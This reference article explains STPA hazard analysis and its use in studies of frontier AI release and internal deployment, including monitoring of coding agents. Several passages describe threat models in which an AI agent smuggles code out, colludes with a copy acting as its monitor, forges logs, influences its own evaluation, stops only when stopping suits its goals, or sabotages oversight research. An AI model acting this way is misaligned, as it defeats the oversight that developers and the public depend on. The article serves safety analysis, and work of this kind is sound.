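# Unsafe control actions found in STPA hazard analyses of frontier model deployment

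## What an unsafe control action is, and how STPA finds one

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for aircraft, spacecraft, power plants and other systems that rely heavily on software. Its main output is a list of unsafe control actions. A control action is a command or decision that a person, organisation or machine uses to change something it controls. It is unsafe when giving or withholding it leads to danger in the circumstances. For example, a pilot takes an unsafe control action by braking too late after landing, and a company may take one by approving a new AI model before its testers have finished. Since 2023, a few researchers have used STPA and related methods to look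 for such decisions in the release and use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

### From broken parts to inadequate control

Older methods of hazard analysis start with component failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and the fragments injure somebody. These methods treat an accident as a chain of events, which engineers can prevent by making one of the events less likely or by putting a barrier between two of them. Engineers can also estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole chain. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component or step can fail and with what effect, is one of these methods.

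The arithmetic holds only if the parts behave in the assembled system as they do on the test bench, affect one another in simple and known ways, and fail at random. Electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software and people do not fail at random. A program with a wrong specification will carry out that specification every time.

Leveson and Thomas describe several accidents that the older view explains poorly. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forward to slow an aircraft, would not deploy without that signal, a precaution against their deploying in mid-air. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway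 embankment. In another case, ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. According to the handbook, neither problem started with a broken component.

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when controls do not keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. Controls include backup valves, maintenance procedures, regulations, insurance policies and the habits of a workforce. The chain of failures is a special case, since a broken part is one way for control to be inadequate. Safety is an emergent property of the whole system, so it cannot be determined from the parts alone. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart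 and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI model's scores on tests of fairness, robustness or even "safety" describe a component, and that good scores do not establish that the system around the model is safe.

### The four steps, applied to a landing

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, and STPA is the procedure built on those assumptions. Leveson and Thomas teach STPA with the example of an airliner that has just landed and must slow to a safe speed on the runway.

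Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the death of a passenger or damage to the aircraft. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. In this example, the hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing. The distinction between losses and hazards depends on what the designers can influence. They can influence the aircraft's speed but not what stands beyond the end of the runway, and an aircraft that rolls into an empty field may hurt nobody. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it names a component and is only one of many possible causes, and analysts who start from it tend to overlook the others. Analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, a condition that the system must meet. Here, the aircraft must be slowing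 at or above a certain rate within a set number of seconds after touchdown.

Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who and what controls the aircraft's speed. A controller is a person, team, organisation or program that decides and acts to keep a process within safe limits. On the runway, the two that matter are the flight crew and an automatic brake unit, which the crew can arm in advance to brake by itself. Arrows pointing down the page stand for control actions. The crew arms the unit, switches it off or brakes by hand, and the unit sends a brake command to the wheels. Arrows pointing up stand for feedback, which is information about the state of what a controller controls, such as the speed of the wheels and whether they bear weight. The controller uses feedback to maintain its process model, its picture of what it controls, which can be wrong or out of date. The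 pilots' process model is what they believe about the aircraft, and the brake unit's is a stored value such as "landed" or "in flight".

The diagram can extend upwards to include air traffic control and the levels above it. An arrow means that a controller can send a command to the recipient, which may not follow it. The diagram sometimes reveals a flaw before any further analysis, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to make a decision, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part.

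The third step yields the unsafe control actions. The analysts take each control action in turn and look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

| How the control action is unsafe | The automatic brake unit | The safety constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | does not brake after touchdown, although the crew has armed it | must brake after touchdown whenever the crew has armed it |
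| Given | brakes during a normal take-off | must not brake during a normal take-off |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | starts to brake too many seconds after touchdown | must start to brake within a fixed number of seconds |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed | must go on braking until the aircraft reaches taxiing speed |

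They hold that these four categories are provably complete. The claim is easier to accept once one sees how broad the "given" category is. It includes braking too weakly, too hard, or on one side only. The fourth category applies only to actions that last, so it is empty for an instantaneous action such as switching the brake unit off. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses six categories, separating bad timing from wrong order and stopping too early from going on too long, but they cover the same cases.

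A complete unsafe control action has five parts: a controller, a type, a control action, a context and a link to a hazard. In the second row of the table, the automatic brake unit (controller) gives (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal take-off (context). The linked hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing the highest speed at which the crew can safely abandon the take-off.

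Beginners tend to get the context wrong. Braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, so the context must say when it is dangerous. "The unit brakes, causing a collision" is inadequate because it gives only the result. The context must also describe the actual conditions rather than what the controller believes. "The unit brakes because it has wrongly registered a landing" includes a cause, which belongs in the next step. Analysts also can't drop an entry because a safeguard exists. If the automatic unit does not brake, the pilots can brake by hand, but the entry stays because STPA is a worst-case method and the manual backup would not justify designing the unit to stay idle.

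Unsafe control actions take the same form whether the controller is a person or a machine. For example, "The crew does not switch off the brake unit when the brakes behave abnormally" is an unsafe control action. This is much of STPA's appeal for studying organisations, where most controllers are people and committees.

Finally, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a correct one would fail to take effect. Suppose the crew has armed the unit, the aircraft is rolling down the runway, and the unit does not brake. The unit may have broken down, or it may be working as designed while its process model still shows the aircraft in the air because no touchdown signal has arrived. The signal may be missing because the wheels are sliding on a film of water and turning too slowly, a filter is delaying the speed reading, a crosswind landing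 is producing contradictory signals, or a sensor has failed. The speed reading may also drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, so that the process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped.

The pilots may see a fault warning and leave the unit on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off. Some scenarios contain no unsafe control action, such as when the unit sends the brake command in time but a wiring fault keeps it from reaching the brakes. The remedy depends on the cause. A spare wheel-speed sensor would help if the first one had failed, but it would do nothing about the water.

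Leveson and Thomas, who are promoting their own method, report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional techniques found and many more, at much lower cost. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, treat this as contested. Drawing on a risk assessment textbook, they suggest that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones, and they describe it as slow to learn and apply. They also complained that there was no standardised approach, but the engineering body SAE International published one in March 2025. It is safer to conclude that STPA is a good way to find causes that involve no failure, since the evidence that it is better across the board comes largely from its inventors.

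### The path of a frontier model, and the usual list of its risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Managers and researchers at the developer decide whether and how to train it. Evaluators, some from outside the company, then test it for dangerous abilities. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, early access to GPT-4 to check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Many developers next use the model inside the company, often before the public sees it, which is known as internal deployment. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstruct from public documents who is in charge at this stage. They describe an executive-level safety officer who can authorise temporary internal use before a full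 audit is complete. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, with board oversight at both companies. The developer's leadership decides on public release. After that, other companies, called deployers, build the model into their own products and decide what customers may do with it, and users decide what to ask of it. When something goes wrong, an incident-response team at the developer investigates and chooses the remedy. California law gives the developer 15 days to report a safety incident to regulators, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

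Organisations that manage risk usually keep a risk register, which is a list of the risks they have identified. It is commonly sorted by type of harm and often includes a rating and the name of somebody responsible. Koessler and Schuett use "risk" to mean the possibility that an undesired event will occur. They strongly recommend sorted lists of risks to AI developers, because sorting helps people notice what is missing. They also describe the usual way of ranking the entries, which is to score each one for consequence and likelihood, often from one to five. Catalogues of AI risks that researchers publish for the whole field are registers in the same sense.

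An airline's risk register might list "runway overrun" as severe but rare. An unsafe control action instead specifies who does what and under which conditions, and it has no probability because STPA assumes the worst case. One line in a register may therefore correspond to a dozen unsafe control actions spread over several controllers, and a single unsafe control action may contribute to several of the listed risks. Comparing the number of entries is not enough to determine whether STPA adds something to a register.

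### How the method reached AI

Dobbe (2022) made the early argument for bringing STPA to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which criticized work on AI safety for concentrating on the mathematics of the model and neglecting the people and institutions around it. One of the chapter's cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on an automated risk classification, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In STPA's terms, the process model was deficient because it did not represent what a false accusation would do to a family. Later that year, in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about adopting STPA and FMEA. They concluded that the two methods could give useful structure to the assessment of social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit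 into the fast pace of machine-learning work.

In 2023, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues published worked cases in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*. They analysed two systems used in the United States, a score that tells doctors and pharmacists how likely a patient is to misuse prescription drugs and facial recognition in police investigations. They treated the development team's choices as control actions, so failing to define success in social and ethical terms counted as an unsafe control action. They also adjusted the four types of unsafe control action, replacing the standard question about an action's duration with one about whether there was too much or too little of it. They found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions in the police case.

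In the drug case, the analysis showed early on that developers had tuned the score to reduce the diversion of drugs to illegal use, while the programme's stated purpose was to prevent addiction and overdose deaths. A patient turned away because of a high score might go to more dangerous sources. Other researchers had already found this mismatch after a good deal of work, so the case is evidence that STPA can find a known problem quickly, but not that it finds new ones. The team worked from public material such as manuals and patents, and had no access to the drug score or the police version of the recognition system.

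In July 2023, Koessler and Schuett recommended STPA, with reservations, to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people. They expected it to help more with keeping a dangerous model under control than with giving it the right goals, and advised starting with a simpler technique and saving STPA for complicated questions. *Beyond the ML Model*, from the same month, applied STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image system in a case study of professional artists who used it. Use of these methods spread slowly. In 2025, Hong and colleagues observed that most studies outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars still only discussed how one might use hazard analysis. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues, writing about AI agents inside a frontier developer, still described the application of STPA to frontier AI as recent.

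## Choosing the losses, the boundary and the controllers

Analysts look for unsafe control actions only among those in the control structure, so they don't examine the decisions of a controller missing from it. The analysis also leaves out any decision that harms only people whose losses are not on the list. Analysts choose the losses and the controllers in the first two steps, before they look for unsafe control actions.

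Suppose a software firm builds a frontier model into a tool that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, and the developer later replaces the model with a version that handles some symptoms worse. If the analysts draw the boundary around the developer, they treat the firm and the nurses as part of the environment and assume the worst about it. They can still find that the developer changed the model without testing it on medical questions. If the boundary also includes the firm, the nurses and the medical device regulator, the analysts can ask whether anybody tells the firm that the model has changed, whether the firm can go back to the old version, and whether the regulator hears about errors and can order the tool withdrawn. The accident is the same in both analyses, but only the one with the wider boundary can produce safety constraints for anybody other than the developer.

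There are still good reasons to draw a narrow boundary. Carlucci and colleagues explain that analysts can usually place it around whatever the stakeholders have some control over. A company studying its own procedures can change who approves a release, but it cannot change the law. A regulator has much less reason to draw the boundary at the edge of the company.

### One developer and its coding agent

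Carlucci and colleagues drew the narrow boundary and published enough detail for a reader to follow each choice. They studied an AI agent that writes code for the staff of the company that built it. Their concern was loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The danger is greatest where the agent can alter the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test it.

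The company is a composite that the team assembled from the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Californian and European law, and research on how to contain untrustworthy models. They warn that real developers may not have all the controls they describe.

Those controls are substantial. Other AI models read the agent's sessions, including its written reasoning, and flag suspicious ones. A further automated stage filters and summarises the flagged sessions, and a small team reads a few of them. OpenAI reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes, and Anthropic reported that its staff review roughly thirty summaries a week. People check the agent's code before it is added to the shared codebase, and they must usually approve any command that is not on a permitted list. Some agents also run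 in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. The analysts then looked for what could go wrong with all of these controls in place, which makes the results more interesting than criticism of a company without safeguards. The weakness of a composite is that it may have gaps or strengths that no single company has.

The six losses are all losses to the developer and its executives:

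- intellectual property or proprietary information
- the integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- its reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- regulatory compliance or legal standing
- human control over its internal infrastructure or code

The team concentrated on the first and the last. They deliberately left out death and injury, which come first in an analysis of an airliner. Carlucci and colleagues assign loss of life, and loss of human control over critical infrastructure or the planet, to society, which they treat as a stakeholder one level up. A stolen model is lost property to the company and uncontrolled proliferation to everyone else, and they argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That is a fair reason to keep the diagram small, but harm to outsiders then counts only to the extent that it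 also damages the company's finances, reputation or legal standing.

The team derived eight hazards from these losses. They work through H-4 in the main text: "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model." H-2 is that "AI-generated outputs are integrated without effective independent verification", and H-6 is that "Operational velocity exceeds the detection and intervention latency of the oversight pipeline", meaning that the agent acts faster than anybody can notice and step in. In the other five, the agent has more permissions than its task needs, automated filters alone decide which monitoring data people see, somebody gives the agent a problem beyond what tests have shown it can handle, the agent influences the criteria or data the company uses to evaluate it, or the company can no longer safely shut the agent down or undo its work. None of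 the eight requires a model with bad intentions, and all of them describe arrangements that the company can change.

Inverting H-4 gives the constraint that safeguards must at all times match or exceed what the deployed model can do. The team adds two fallbacks. If the model's capabilities exceed its safeguards, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to work they can cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in the meantime, repair the harm, and keep the model off until new safeguards have proved adequate. Doing the same for all eight hazards gives 24 constraints. The inversion is almost mechanical and adds little to the hazard. The fallbacks are more useful because they require things a company either has or lacks, such as a way to detect the mismatch. They do not specify who must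 detect it, which depends on the controllers.

The diagram has three controllers and seven control actions, and what they ultimately control is the company's code:

| Controller | Control actions | Unsafe control actions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | stop a running copy of the agent; give it instructions by chat; change its permissions | 11 |
| Safety and security oversight | stop a running copy of the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's | 5 |
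| AI coding agent | write code; run commands on the company's computers | 6 |

The agent is both a controller, because it changes the code, and a controlled process, because the engineer and the oversight staff can instruct or stop it. The 22 unsafe control actions include the engineer leaving the agent with more permissions than its task requires, and the agent running commands that go beyond its task. None of the 22 falls under the fourth type, in which a control action stops too soon or goes on too long. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios for these actions, and a separate instance grouped the scenarios into 35 general types.

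H-4 shows how much the choice of controllers matters. Safeguards fall behind a model when somebody deploys a stronger model or declines to strengthen the safeguards. Neither decision is among the seven control actions, and the people who approve the model for use and set its safeguards are not in the diagram, although their decisions bear most directly on the hazard. The team nevertheless links 18 of the 22 entries to H-4. In one of them, an engineer stops an agent that is working normally, and it is hard to see how that would leave the safeguards weaker than the model.

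In the same paper, Carlucci and colleagues also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method that looks for missing controllers, duties and feedback in a written description of how a system should run. AI developers publish no such description, so the team wrote one from the public documents. They found fifteen controllers: five AI systems such as monitors and code reviewers, four pieces of infrastructure such as access controls, and six human roles. One of these roles is the executive-level safety officer, who can approve early internal use, but the documents identify nobody with the matching power to narrow a deployment.

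For the STPA, the team merged this larger set of controllers into three to keep the model manageable, so they never checked the safety officer's approval against the four types of unsafe control action. (A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to a hazard, used six functions.) Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. Their own paper supports this, since one team working from one set of documents identified fifteen controllers for one purpose and three for another.

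### Narrower scopes and a general loop

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also puts the boundary around one AI company but examines only part of what is inside it. The scenario comes from a sketch by Korbak and colleagues of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A company lets an AI agent run research experiments on confidential code without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy, and the threat is that the agent will smuggle the code out. Before deployment, one team builds the safeguards and another tests them by attacking them. Mylius leaves out this testing and analyses only the deployment itself, so the analysis begins after the company has decided to deploy the agent.

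The six losses are again the company's own. Mylius pursues one of them, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and notes that a full study might add other people's losses, such as harm to national security. The paper shows 4 of 18 hazards and follows one, that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not do so. The control actions are numbered up to at least 24, and Mylius prints unsafe control actions for four of them. The aim was to demonstrate the method, so the printed entries are not necessarily the most serious ones, and Mylius does not claim that the four chosen for closer study are.

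A narrow scope allows a more detailed diagram. The diagram in Mylius has a trusted monitor, a second monitor that is a copy of the agent and might collude with it, a human auditor, a model that edits suspicious code, and a program that wipes the agent's memory between tasks. One unsafe control action is a failed wipe, which lets the agent carry information from one task into the next. The three-controller diagram of Carlucci and colleagues has no memory wipe, so the third step could not have produced that entry, however carefully it was done.

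Analysts can narrow the boundary much further. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the system is a software tool that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. Its controllers are the model, the checks on its output, a procedure for voting between outputs, a gate that exports the results and an on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. Few analyses of a whole company would reach this level of detail, but none of these controllers decides whether anyone should rely on the tool.

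*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses one general control loop instead of modelling an individual company. In the loop, a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI, with one channel for commands and another for feedback. The paper builds a checklist of causes that analysts can reuse wherever the same loop appears in their own diagrams. Each row links a hazard and a control action to a way the action can fail, and then to the trait of advanced AI behind the failure. In one row the control action is a kill switch, and the AI stops only when stopping does not interfere with its own goals. An engineer responsible for a particular system can read the row from effect to cause, while someone drafting rules for AI in general may prefer to start from the cause.

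Barrett and colleagues choose losses much more broadly than the company lists, and mention economic collapse and human extinction as possibilities. Their boundary is narrow, though, and covers only the operating phase. They exclude the managers and regulators above the human controller, interactions between separate AI systems, controllers that are AI systems or rely on AI, and people who try to subvert control. Missing or vague regulation can still count as a cause, because it may leave the operator without adequate safety constraints, but they do not analyze the regulator's own decisions. They also decline to address whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, so their analysis does not cover the release decision. Their one worked case is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. A fixed control loop like this can help explain why a known controller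 fails, but it is not suited to discovering that a controller is missing, because the loop includes one from the start.

### Up the chain to boards, courts and the public

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's 2012 book, Sourbut advises analysts to "think up the chain". Deployment includes monitoring and maintenance, and it follows design and research. Company management oversees both deployment and research, setting goals, providing resources and receiving reports. Sourbut places company boards, government regulators and courts above management, and then the wider public, whose ability to understand and deliberate about events also acts as a check. A small diagram in the essay simplifies this chain to an agent, its user, research and development, deployment and monitoring, company leadership, and society.

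Sourbut tests each controller by its ability to sense, understand, decide and act, and gives three examples. A deployer monitors its AI through logs, so forged logs hide what the AI is doing. A regulator may have too few people to analyse what it learns, or may fall under the industry's influence. The public may lose the economic or political power it needs to act on its worries. These examples sketch how control weakens, and *Engineering a Safer World* contains no list of unsafe control actions.

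The essay also raises a difficulty for every diagram in this field. An aircraft's brakes cannot influence the aviation authority, but Sourbut argues that a capable AI agent could act on any level of the hierarchy above it, by spreading propaganda, influencing lawmakers or sabotaging the research meant to oversee it. A diagram that shows only commands running down and information running up would then omit some of the most important arrows. Carlucci and colleagues include one such effect in their hazard about an agent that influences its own evaluation, but their boundary stops at the company, so their analysis could not cover an agent's effect on a regulator.

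*STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, an undated chapter on a personal website with no named author, has the widest boundary. It treats the global political economy of frontier AI as the system. The author counts fourteen controllers, including governments, investors, AI laboratories, chip and cloud suppliers, and the companies that build products on models. The chapter reports 26 control actions and 65 unsafe control actions. It describes nine loss scenarios but does not list the 65 unsafe control actions, so readers cannot check them.

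In one of its scenarios, competition authorities look for concentration in mergers, while the author argues that in AI it comes about through long-term contracts for computing power, which no merger review covers. An analysis limited to one company could not include that mismatch. But the wide boundary leaves each controller thinly treated. The analysis has 26 control actions for 14 controllers, fewer than two each, although a legislature or a large laboratory makes far more kinds of decision than that. The losses, which concern jobs, the concentration of power and war, are also only distantly related to whether a particular model was ready for release.

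A 2025 post by Ayvali may also have a wide scope. Mylius describes it as applying STPA to the broader AI development process, and Barrett and colleagues cite it for the use of STPA during development. That scope would include stages before deployment, which both of them leave aside.

### When an evaluator is a controller

Evaluators are hard to place on these diagrams because two that run identical tests can have different roles. An evaluator is a controller of the release if the company's rules or the law require its approval, so that it can hold a model back. If it only tests the model and reports to leaders who may release it anyway, it supplies feedback.

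Suppose testers miss a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and the model is released. If the testers had the power to block the release, they committed the unsafe control action by approving a model with a dangerous ability. If they could only report their findings, the unsafe control action belongs to the leaders who released the model, and the testers' mistake appears in the next step of the analysis, the loss scenario, as wrong feedback to those leaders. A company might respond to wrong feedback by adding a second, independent set of tests, but testers who can block a release also need rules about when they may lift a block and who may overrule them. An analyst who treats such testers only as a source of feedback will miss the possibility that they lift a block too soon.

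Mylius similarly treats evaluation results as information that feeds a controller's process model. When outsiders scrutinise a company, however, Mylius counts their requests as control actions and the company's responses as feedback. An evaluator with no say over release may therefore still control something smaller, such as whether the company has to hand over documents. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes a related distinction between control and after-the-fact review. A report that arrives after release cannot prevent it, but may inform the decision to keep the model in use.

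Carlucci and colleagues count fifteen controllers in their STECA, but on a stricter reading several of these only supply feedback, so the total would be lower. A human reviewer who accepts or rejects a code change is plainly a controller, and so is an automated classifier that blocks an agent's action. The AI code reviewer and a set of automated security tests, however, only pass their findings to the human reviewer, and the first-stage monitor only flags sessions for others to examine.

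The position of government testing bodies in the diagram may change. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* describes national AI safety institutes as voluntary partners of the laboratories and proposes making evaluation before deployment legally mandatory. Such a law would guarantee feedback, but it would make an institute a controller of release only if it also let the institute stop a release.

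### Which controllers the exercises cover

The table below compares the five exercises that look beyond a single product. "Full list" means the analysts checked every control action they had drawn for that controller against the types of unsafe control action and published the results. "Sketch" means they described ways the controller could fail without such a list.

| Exercise | Developer | Evaluator | Deployer | User | Regulator |
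|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues (STPA part) | full list for an engineer and oversight staff | nothing | nothing | only the developer's own engineer | nothing |
| Mylius | part of a list, for four control actions | nothing on testing before deployment | nothing | nothing printed | nothing |
| Barrett and colleagues | sketch, as a general human controller | nothing | one worked case, an intelligence agency | nothing | nothing beyond its effect on the operator |
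| *Engineering a Safer World* | sketch | nothing | sketch | in the diagram only | sketch |
| *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* | sketch; entries counted but not printed | brief sketch | brief sketch | nothing; users are what the others control | sketch; entries counted but not printed |

None of these exercises gives a full list for all five kinds of controller, or for any controller outside the developer. Even the full list from Carlucci and colleagues leaves out the developer's leadership. The "user" in that exercise is an employee who can stop the agent and change its permissions, which a member of the public using a chatbot cannot do. Six of the 22 entries belong to the AI agent, which fits none of the five columns.

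Analysts who start from a particular system have given users and deployers more attention than those who start from the whole chain from a model's developer to its regulator. Charnetzki's *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study* (2025), slides about a language model that draws on retrieved documents, includes hazard scenarios in which users rely on the system too much or too little. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI and tried it on three cases, one of them a generative model.

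Combining the partial lists would not produce the missing analysis. The exercises start from different losses, so a decision that counts as unsafe in one may not count as unsafe in another. They also stop at different boundaries, and much could go wrong where one organisation hands over to the next. In the nurses' tool example, a list for the developer and a list for the software firm could each be complete within its own boundary, and neither might record that nobody was required to tell the firm about the new model.

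## Unsafe control actions in the decision to release a model

No published STPA exercise lists the ways a company's leaders could go wrong when they approve a model for use. That approval is simple enough to analyze under all four types of unsafe control action, and the result gives a baseline for judging what the exercises did find about release.

### One approval and the four types

The controller is the leadership of a company that develops a frontier model. Its control action is to approve deployment of the model, either to the company's own staff or to the public. The hazard, H-4 in the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, is that safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do.

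An approval takes only a moment, but leaders often attach conditions to it. They may limit a model to selected customers, or let staff use it for a month while testers finish. The permission and its limits then last until somebody ends them, and either can stop too soon or go on too long, which is the fourth type of unsafe control action.

The table below is this reference's own illustration. None of its entries comes from a published exercise.

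| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard | Safety constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Not given | approval of a corrected model | the version in service has a dangerous fault that the corrected one removes | H-4 | Leadership must approve a tested correction within a fixed time or take the faulty version out of service |
| Leadership | Given | approval of a model | evaluators tested only an earlier version, and later training has added a dangerous ability | H-4 | Leadership must approve only the exact version that evaluators tested |
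| Leadership | Given | approval of a model | evaluators have found an ability that the planned safeguards cannot contain | H-4 | Leadership must withhold approval until the safeguards cover every dangerous ability found |
| Leadership | Given too early | approval of a model | evaluators are still testing it for dangerous abilities | H-4 | Leadership must not approve before evaluators have completed and reported an agreed set of tests |
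| Leadership | Given out of order | approval of a model | the monitors and filters planned for it are not yet running | H-4 | Approval must not take effect until engineers confirm that the safeguards are running |
| Leadership | Stopped too soon | restriction to selected customers | nobody has yet tested the safeguards meant for general use | H-4 | Leadership must keep the restriction until those safeguards have passed their tests |
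| Leadership | Applied too long | temporary permission for internal use | the model has gained new tools or abilities since leadership gave the permission | H-4 | Temporary permission must lapse on a fixed date, or when the model changes, unless leadership renews it |

The first row is the easiest to miss because holding a model back seems cautious even when whatever stays in use is less safe. The constraint in that row also conflicts with the one on unfinished tests, since a corrected model is a new version and evaluators need time to test it. STPA does not resolve such conflicts, but it reveals them early enough for a company to decide in advance what to do. The company might shut the faulty version down while tests run, or accept a shorter set of tests for urgent corrections.

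Approving a model too early and approving it on tests of an earlier version can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Leaders who approve too early know, or could easily find out, that some results are still pending. Leaders who rely on tests of an earlier version may have a complete and favourable set of results, but their process model contains the false belief that this model has passed. Requiring evaluators to finish before approval would not catch this error, but recording exactly which version they tested would, provided somebody compares the record with the version about to be released.

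Several loss scenarios could explain the mistake. The developer may have kept training the model after giving evaluators a copy, in which case training should be frozen during the tests. The evaluators' report may give the product's name but not the version, in which case the report should state both. Or the leaders may know about the change and judge it too small to matter, with a launch date already set. In that case, the developer needs a written definition of how far a model may change before testing starts again.

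There is some evidence that developers work under time pressure, which can cause unsafe release decisions. In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on preparedness, replied that automation had helped it to strike "a good balance". Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, and the reports don't prove that OpenAI approved a model before its evaluators had finished. But they are a reason to ask who decides how long a review should take.

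"Finished" also needs a definition, because evaluators can always run one more test, and those from outside the company usually have limited access to the model and little time with it. Unless everyone agrees on a list of tests beforehand, leaders can decide what counts as complete when they make the release decision. An early approval also stays in the table of unsafe control actions even if the outstanding tests later find no problems, because STPA assumes the worst case.

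### Powers without owners in the public documents

The nearest published counterpart to this table is the set of findings about deployment in the study by Carlucci and colleagues. These findings come from the STECA part of the study, a search for gaps in a written description of how a company intends to operate. The STPA part covers seven control actions, none of which is a decision to release a model.

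The team broke its description of a composite developer into 21 rows, each with a controller, a control action, the controlled process, and the feedback by which the controller can observe that process. At this stage the team used only companies' own publications and laws already in force. It labelled each element as explicit, implied or absent, and where the sources did not cover a question of governance, it recorded the gap rather than guessing. The team found about 50 places where the description was incomplete or inconsistent.

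The gaps are unevenly spread. Public documents describe monitors, sandboxes and code review in some detail, and the team mostly complains about quantity there, such as whether reviewers can keep up. Five of the 21 rows have no stated feedback. They cover the policy on access to sensitive resources, catastrophic risk assessment, scaling decisions, temporary deployment, and the power to pause.

Two of those rows concern release. In one, an executive-level safety officer may authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before a full audit is complete, but the documents do not specify what information the officer receives. In the other, the company can pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model if confidence in it drops, for instance by falling back on a weaker, trusted model. The documents do not specify who holds that power. Carlucci and colleagues call this a permissive/restrictive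 asymmetry because they found a named controller for widening a deployment but none for narrowing it.

The officer's power is in effect an authorised form of the early approval in the table above. A company may have good reason to allow this, since staff who use a model at work will find faults that formal tests miss. The more serious concern is a temporary permission that outlives its purpose, as in the last row of the table. An officer without feedback may not learn that the model has changed, and nobody else is explicitly responsible for ending the permission.

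However, the asymmetry is weaker than the label suggests. In a separate row, the same officer makes scaling decisions, which the team describes as authorising or restricting capability levels, training intensity and the scope of deployment. The paper does not reconcile this power to restrict with the claim that only the power to expand has an owner. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because the documents name nobody who must pull back a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

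Like the power to pause, three other control actions have no named owner, a pattern the team calls absent controllers. Nobody is named to maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a model may reach, to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarise it for the state of California every quarter, or to report incidents to the regulator. Carlucci and colleagues find the gap over risk assessment especially striking because Californian law requires the work, so outsiders could expect to check who does it. The gap also matters for release, because an officer deciding whether staff may use an unaudited model needs that assessment and cannot follow up on it if nobody is responsible for it.

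The remaining pattern is that the documents do not identify who writes the policies that safeguards enforce. They list four mechanisms for enforcing limits on an agent: access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes. A sandbox can apply its settings perfectly even if someone chose them for a much weaker model. Code reviewers are unlikely to notice such a mismatch because they judge one change at a time, and many reasonable exceptions can add up to a policy that nobody would have approved as a whole. Leaders who approve a new model "with existing safeguards" are relying on those settings.

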